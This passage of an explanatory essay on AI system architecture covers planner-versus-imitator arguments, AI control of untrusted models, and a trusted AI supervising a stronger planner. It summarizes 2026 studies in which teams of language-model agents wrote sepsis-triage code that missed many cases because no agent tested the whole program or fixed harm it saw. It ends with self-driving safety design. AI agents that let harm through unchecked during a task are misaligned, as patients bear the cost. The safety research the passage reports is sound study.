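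*Foom & Doom 2* uses a partly made-up example to estimate how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. An untrained model might have one chance in $10^{50}$ of correctly proving a difficult theorem. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 percent, training on preferences to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to 30 percent. Pretraining therefore multiplies the chance by $10^{47}$, and everything afterwards multiplies it by 300. The example doesn't show that the later training is unimportant, because that factor of 300 turns a model that almost always fails into one that people can use.

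One reply is that developers can combine the two approaches. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects any return to MuZero-like systems to be gradual and probably to use language models as components. He also thinks that interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted models would carry over. A planner that started as a language model would have human habits as well as a reward slot.

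Another reply, from a commenter on the 2026 essay, is that developers could keep training an AI's character while it learns. The commenter thought this would more likely than not produce "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes objected that an AI inventing new fields must have some way to decide which of its ideas to keep. He thinks that way of deciding amounts to an objective, and that the influence of pretraining will fade as the AI learns more from that objective. The commenter answered that character training could remain a fixed part of the training mixture, so its share need not shrink to zero. Neither offered experimental evidence.

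Byrnes tests his own view by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. He doubts that today's kind of model would develop new sciences there, as humanity did from nothing. But *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions that OpenAI used a large number of agents working together to get its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the motion of fluids. That makes it harder to argue that language models stay close to what people already know. It doesn't show whether imitation or reinforcement learning produced the result, and Byrnes would expect the danger to grow if it was reinforcement learning.

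The argument is strongest when it compares a pure imitator with an agent that has only a reward function, but developers are already mixing the two. In the pure case, separation adds a danger because the agent doesn't automatically acquire roughly human values, as an imitator does. But separation also gives developers a distinct component where they can correct bad values, which a pure imitator lacks.

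### Sound parts in an unsound whole

Wentworth argues that you can understand a system's parts and how they are connected without understanding the whole. He understands transistors, how to wire them into a processor, and how to program a neural network on it, but he still doesn't know what a trained network is doing. He also argues that safe parts don't guarantee a safe system. Transistors have no goals, but if an AI with goals is possible at all, people can build one out of transistors.

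He allows for an exception when every part is a capable agent that wants a good result and can predict what the whole will do, because the parts could then coordinate to keep the whole safe. They can't do this if each part sees only its own piece of the work, just as a person could check every logic gate in a computer for suspicious behaviour without stopping a malicious program.

Commenters pointed to chip factories and the Linux kernel, which people collectively understand despite their huge numbers of parts. One thought that good interfaces made this possible, and that optimists were relying on language to be such an interface. Wentworth considers natural language a leaky interface, since clients often fail to explain to a seller what they want. The examples show that people can sometimes combine understandable parts into an understandable whole, but both systems were deliberately engineered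 rather than learned from data.

The researcher Roman Leventov makes a related objection to Eric Drexler's "open agency" proposal, which would divide planning, decisions and auditing among separate AI components under human direction. He argues that good people can make up a harmful corporation, and that ant colonies and totalitarian states have many parts but goals that are very hard to change. He adds that even if people can interpret every component, they still have to interpret the system the components form. Leventov expects any AGI to have several components and thinks safety claims have to be about particular designs. He doesn't conclude that a single black box is better.

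Adding a part to check the others creates new problems. *Foom & Doom 2* considers a trusted AI supervising a more capable AI that spends six months planning a new company. To judge any one decision, the supervisor would have to learn most of what the stronger AI had learned, so checking 0.1 percent of the decisions would be almost as much work as checking them all. The supervisor's own motives could also change as it learned.

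### Teams of AI agents

A team of language-model agents is an extreme case of separate parts. Each part is a complete AI with a job description, and the parts communicate in text that people can read. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as one agent running the same model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Meeting both targets was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The single agent did the whole job itself. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't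 message each other.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two. On a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's behaviour alone or in one team was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in another team.

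On the sepsis task, the main reason seems to be that no agent in the team took responsibility for the whole program. Coders tested their own modules but often didn't run the finished program on real data, and they were less likely than the single agent to fix a harmful result when they saw one. Across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but only 4 points higher after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the news task, however, this explanation consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

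Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. The document alone hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but Srinivasan and colleagues think it made agents more cautious within their own modules.

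These results depend on treating the single agent's choice as the right one, but a team that missed sepsis cases to save money was still following one of its two instructions. All five models were also versions of Claude.

Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of agents, each working for a different person, to a single coordinator that served everybody, in 77 scenarios. The table gives their results for Claude Opus 5.

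| What people shared | One coordinator | Separate agents that could talk | A change that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for software changes | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A full clinic calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled | 71% | Stricter booking instructions, which raised it to 95% |
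| Group orders and bookings | Met a particular request about twice as often | About half the coordinator's rate | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

With the computing budget, agents in larger teams often did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when the agents couldn't message each other, although they could still read shared patient notes.

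The group orders show how an interface can fail even when the agents on both sides act reasonably. In 94 to 99 percent of the completed orders, someone had sent the important request to the agent that placed the order. But the request had reached that agent's working text before it checked out in only 47 to 67 percent of them. Blocking early checkout rescued 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them rescued 46 percent. Putting one agent in charge of checkout hardly helped, even though a lead agent had worked well for the computing budget.

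Copies of one model can also fail because they think alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave each of nine agents in a group a different private number. This raised the average number of completions from 6.00 to 7.25 for one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 for another. When all nine agents got the same number, the first model's groups did worse than with no number. Two other models showed no significant change.

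These results don't transfer directly to Byrnes's design, because a planner and a world model wouldn't have conflicts over a calendar. But the sepsis team's mistake could easily happen there. If engineers test each part and nobody tests the combination, every test can pass while the system does harm. Separation makes this failure possible, because a single black box can only be tested as a whole.

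### Driving software

Companies have built self-driving cars both ways. In a staged pipeline, perception software turns sensor readings into a list of objects, prediction software estimates where each object will go, and a planner chooses a path. Engineers can test each stage on its own and look up what it output before a crash.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The perception system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was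 looking away, and Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking while its own software was driving. Investigators could tell that information about Herzberg was lost between perception and prediction because the stages had labelled outputs.

Tesla, by contrast, replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code with a single end-to-end network for city streets, according to the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the work, has argued that the boundary between perception and planning is hard to define, because a decision such as whether to drive through a puddle or swerve into an empty oncoming lane depends on both at once. He also says the network isn't wholly unreadable, since engineers can have it produce a map of nearby objects. As with a probe, though, the network might not use the information in the map to steer.

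Waymo described a hybrid system in December 2025. Waymo trains the components together, and they exchange unlabelled numbers, as in an end-to-end network. But the system also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts, and a separate layer checks the planned path before the car follows it. This design keeps information from getting lost between stages and still gives the checking layer explicit information to work with.

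Mobileye, which makes driving systems for other car companies, has gone furthest in writing down what such a checker should verify. Its 2017 safety model gives a minimum distance behind the car in front:

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. If both cars are going 20 metres per second, $\rho$ is half a second, and $a$, $b_r$ and $b_f$ are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the rear car needs a gap of about 43 metres. Engineers can prove that this distance prevents a rear-end collision if the assumptions hold. But if the perception software reports that a car 35 metres away is 50 metres away,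 the checker will not detect that the gap is too short.

Mobileye uses two perception systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar (laser ranging). If each fails once in about 32,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail together only about once in a billion hours. This makes testing practical, because each system needs tens of thousands of hours of testing rather than a billion. But if just 1 percent of one system's failures also occur in the other, perhaps because of heavy snow, both fail together about once in 3 million hours.

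Learned world models make this kind of checking harder. A 2026 article from the University of York points out that these models predict likely outcomes well, but that designers don't usually make them represent safety-relevant facts explicitly. A safety engineer also has to consider what could happen when a sensor degrades or an assumption fails.

Crash records avoid these problems by measuring the whole car, but they require a lot of driving. If a fleet has no fatal crashes in $m$ miles, we can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a fatal crash rate above about $3/m$ per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated this way in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Less serious crashes are more common, so their rate can be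 estimated from fewer miles. By January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver, enough for the company's researchers to find about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers in the same areas.

That is good evidence that those cars were safer on those roads, but it can't show whether a hybrid is safer than an end-to-end network. Waymo's cars have lidar and stay within areas the company has prepared for, while Tesla's figures for customers' cars come from driving with a person who is supposed to take over when needed. A fair comparison would run both kinds of software in the same cars on the same roads. Even then, the result would apply only to the versions tested, and a single update to an end-to-end network can change how it handles every situation.
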